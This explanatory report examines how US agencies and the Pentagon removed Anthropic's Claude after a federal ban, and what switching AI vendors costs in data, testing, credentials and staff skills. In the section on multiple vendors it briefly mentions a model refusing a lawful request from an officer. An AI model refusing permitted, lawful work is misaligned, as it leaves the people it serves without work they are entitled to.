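Dudley compares the AI offers with one that Microsoft made after a series of cyberattacks on the government in the early 2020s. The Biden administration had asked large technology companies for help. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pledged $150 million in technical services, and the company also offered agencies a "free" security upgrade.

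The upgrade was free only for a limited time. ProPublica reported in 2024 that agencies then had to pay for the more expensive licenses or go through the trouble of replacing the software. Former Microsoft employees said the company had planned on this, and had also used the offer to push out competing security vendors. Microsoft said its only goal had been to meet an urgent request from the administration, and that agencies were free to choose other vendors afterward.

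Both accounts could be largely true. Some agencies badly needed better licenses, as the Commerce Department learned from the 2023 email theft. But a company can solve a customer's urgent problem while knowing that the customer will find it hard to leave. Officials who accept a free security product should ask what it will cost in the second year and how they would remove it.

A chatbot should be easier to give up than security software, because removing it doesn't leave thousands of computers unprotected. The ban on Claude provided some evidence for this.

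### Why an agency might want one supplier

The Pentagon seems to rely on Claude in large part because of its earlier choice of cloud company. Defense One reported that Claude was one of two large language models on the department's classified networks, and the only cutting-edge one. A defense official said a key reason was that Anthropic's tools were the easiest to run on Amazon's cloud, which supplies the largest part of the department's main cloud program. Google runs Gemini on its own cloud, while OpenAI and xAI had worked mainly with Microsoft and Oracle.

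Using the easiest product first was sensible. An agency with one supplier has only one security review to finish and one set of connections to build. Fewer companies have access to its data, so it has fewer employees to vet and hackers have fewer keys to steal. The agency also knows whom to blame for a failure, whereas several vendors can blame each other.

Relying on one supplier becomes a problem when the customer wants something the supplier won't give. At the February 24 meeting with Anthropic's leaders, Defense Secretary Hegseth said the department "had many other vendors to choose from", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Other vendors were on the market, but the department did not yet have that choice on the classified networks. A vendor in Anthropic's position can also charge more when the contract is renewed, and any problem at the company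 affects everything the customer does with its model.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has since said that relying on one model was a mistake even apart from the dispute. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports his argument that the lead in the industry changes every month, so the chosen model might have fallen behind its rivals and left the military with a worse tool.

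### How fast the civilian agencies stopped

President Trump announced the ban on Anthropic at 3:47 p.m. on Friday, February 27. The California court's ruling includes internal records of how agencies responded.

- **February 27:** GSA suspended Claude on USAi, a platform where agencies can use models from several companies. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access, and the Federal Housing Finance Agency said it was ending all use.
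- **February 28:** The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorize a Claude model.
- **March 2:** The Treasury announced that it was ending all use.
- **March 3:** The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access.

State Department staff received instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor). Homeland Security's leaders ordered firewall blocks. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's models.

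These agencies could act within days partly because many employees used Claude as a chatbot and had other chatbots available for $1 or less. None seems to have reported a serious disruption, though agencies had little reason to publicize one. Because they acted so quickly, they had no time for a careful handover. On March 2, the Department of Health and Human Services was still telling employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

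Contractors had to change products too. One of Anthropic's partners, which had been paying the company millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that their members had to re-engineer products they sold to the government.

Much of this proved unnecessary for civilian agencies. Judge Lin blocked the ban on March 26, and by September GSA was extending its $1 offer for Claude. An agency that had already rebuilt its work around another model would have paid for that change and would have to pay again if it chose to return.

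### How long the military took

The war with Iran began the day after the ban. Capital Brief cites a Washington Post report that Claude remained a key part of the American campaign. Palantir had built Claude into Maven, a system that analyzes classified data to suggest and rank targets. This use fell within the president's six-month phase-out period, but it shows that the department couldn't stop using Claude as quickly as the Office of Personnel Management had.

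People familiar with the dispute told Defense One that it could take three months or longer, possibly a year or more, before the military again had such a powerful tool on its classified networks. The Pentagon did not know exactly how much it used Claude and was reportedly asking its commands to find out.

In early March, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that offices had to start with systems for critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defense. Contractors had to certify that they had complied. According to CBS News, only Davies could grant exceptions, and only for mission-critical activities.

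The deadline moved twice. Hegseth's original six months would have ended on August 27, and Davies' 180 days on September 2. On April 2, Davies issued an almost identical memo that restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to September 29. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that the second memo no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Judge Lin had blocked that designation a week earlier, which probably explains the change.

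Some of the delay was bureaucratic. The Air Force took until May 21 to issue its own order of less than a page. On July 9, the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find every use of Anthropic's products and report back by August 1. That was difficult because software companies build on each other's products, so a contractor may not know that a program it bought sends requests to Claude. An expert quoted by The Star expected many waiver requests because contractors might also struggle to rule out open-source code that came from Anthropic.

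On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models and that the rest should follow by the end of the month. He said Maven had switched "months ago". The department does not appear to have since announced that it finished on time.

The earlier estimates therefore look reasonable. Maven, probably the most important system, seems to have taken less than six months, and the whole department took more than six. Michael's 90% is a rough figure from an official with a strong interest in showing success, and he didn't say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. The department has not published a total cost.

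Michael also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. This is weak evidence about the companies because the users were comparing new models with one that the department was phasing out and might not have updated. An official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that it did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the models on GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform, less than its lack of agents and email integration.

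The Pentagon had advantages in removing Claude that other agencies might lack. Its leaders treated the job as urgent, three other AI companies already had agreements with it, and Anthropic had offered to help with the handover. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn of CSET also describes the military's version of Claude as more like a chatbot than an agent. It sat on top of existing software and could not act on its own. An agency whose agents hold logins and release payments would have more to remove.

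### What has to change along with the model

Installing the new model may take only minutes. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it is "simple to swap out the models". Most of the cost of changing vendors comes from what the agency has built around the old model.

The first part of the switching cost is moving data. At the benefits office, caseworkers' saved conversations, the agent's logs and any searchable copy of the claims files might be on the vendor's servers. If the office already keeps its own copies, it has little to move. In its memo on buying AI, the White House budget office tells agencies to plan for a switch by asking vendors for portable data, clear prices and help with a handover. The EU's Data Act makes some of these protections law for cloud services. Customers can generally leave with no more than two months' notice, and from January 2027 providers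 may not charge them for switching. Such rules help with exporting files, but a new vendor may still be unable to use the old system's search index.

The office would also have to adapt its prompts and repeat its tests. An instruction that makes one model ask for a missing rent receipt might make another reject the claim. If the office runs 2,000 old claims through the new model and caseworkers spend ten minutes checking each result, the checking takes about 333 hours, or roughly a month for two people. An office without a set of test claims would have to assemble one first.

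The agent's connections to other systems are often harder to replace. Defense One's sources said the military would have to reconfigure the data it fed into the models and reconsider how it shared data with intelligence agencies, which also used Claude widely. The Pentagon's rule on modular systems should reduce this work. At the benefits office, the new agent would need its own credentials and permissions for the tax and rent records. The office would also have to close the old agent's accounts, or its former vendor could still log in to the payment system.

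Staff skills are easy to overlook because no contract lists them. People who have used a model for months learn which answers to double-check. Kahn worries that after a change, staff will look for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. A caseworker who knows that the old agent misread handwritten dates might check every date and miss that the new one confuses monthly with weekly rent. The office could reduce this risk by checking more payments by hand for the first few weeks, although its staff will be at their slowest then.

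Finally, the replacement needs a new authorization. Claude had received approval for the highest levels of unclassified government work in June 2025, and any substitute had to pass its own reviews. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". Choosing a product that FedRAMP has already assessed shortens but does not eliminate this step.

Some of this work can overlap. The office could test the new model on old claims, with the names removed, while officials review its security. But the office can't safely connect the new agent to live files until the review is complete, and caseworkers can't learn how the agent behaves until they use it. The whole process will therefore take longer than its slowest step.

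### Whether several vendors lower the risk

The Pentagon now wants several models on its networks. This should help keep prices down and let an officer whose model refuses a lawful request try another. It helps less with wrong answers, because different companies' models share many errors. Two vendors' models can also go down together if they run on the same company's cloud.

Each new vendor also adds people, keys and software updates that could go wrong. Suppose every vendor has an independent 1% chance per year of a break-in that exposes its customers' files. With three vendors, the benefits office has about a 3% chance a year of at least one. If all three vendors hold every family's file, the expected number of exposed files is three times what it would be with one vendor. If each holds a third of the files, the expected number is the same as with one vendor, but break-ins are more frequent.

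Testing work also grows with the number of vendors. If each vendor releases a new model every two months, an office with one vendor has six to test in a year, and an office with three has 18. An office that can't keep up will either run old versions or install new ones without proper checks.

A shared platform such as USAi can reduce some of this duplication, because an agency can compare models there without building separate connections. USAi was once free, but GSA now charges a platform fee plus the cost of usage. The platform also makes agencies dependent on whoever runs it. On February 27, a single GSA decision removed Claude for every agency that used it through USAi.

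Buying from several vendors lowers dependence only if the agency can move work between them. If three vendors each handle a different task, with their own prompts and connections, the agency is locked in to all three. But a second vendor can be a useful backup without receiving any live data.

The benefits office could authorize a second vendor's agent in advance but keep its login to the claims and payment systems switched off. Every three months, the office could test the agent on old claims with names and bank details removed. Checking 2,000 claims per test would take about 1,300 hours a year, or roughly two-thirds of one caseworker's time, and a smaller sample would take less time. The second vendor would have no standing access to the systems and would hold no family's file that it could lose.

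The office should also practice the change, for example by having the backup agent draft one day's payments each year while caseworkers check them. A practice day would reveal an expired credential or a missing tax-record connection while the main vendor was still available. For an office that pays 300,000 households, this is probably worth the money. A town office that uses a chatbot to draft letters could instead keep copies of its prompts and buy another chatbot if it had to.
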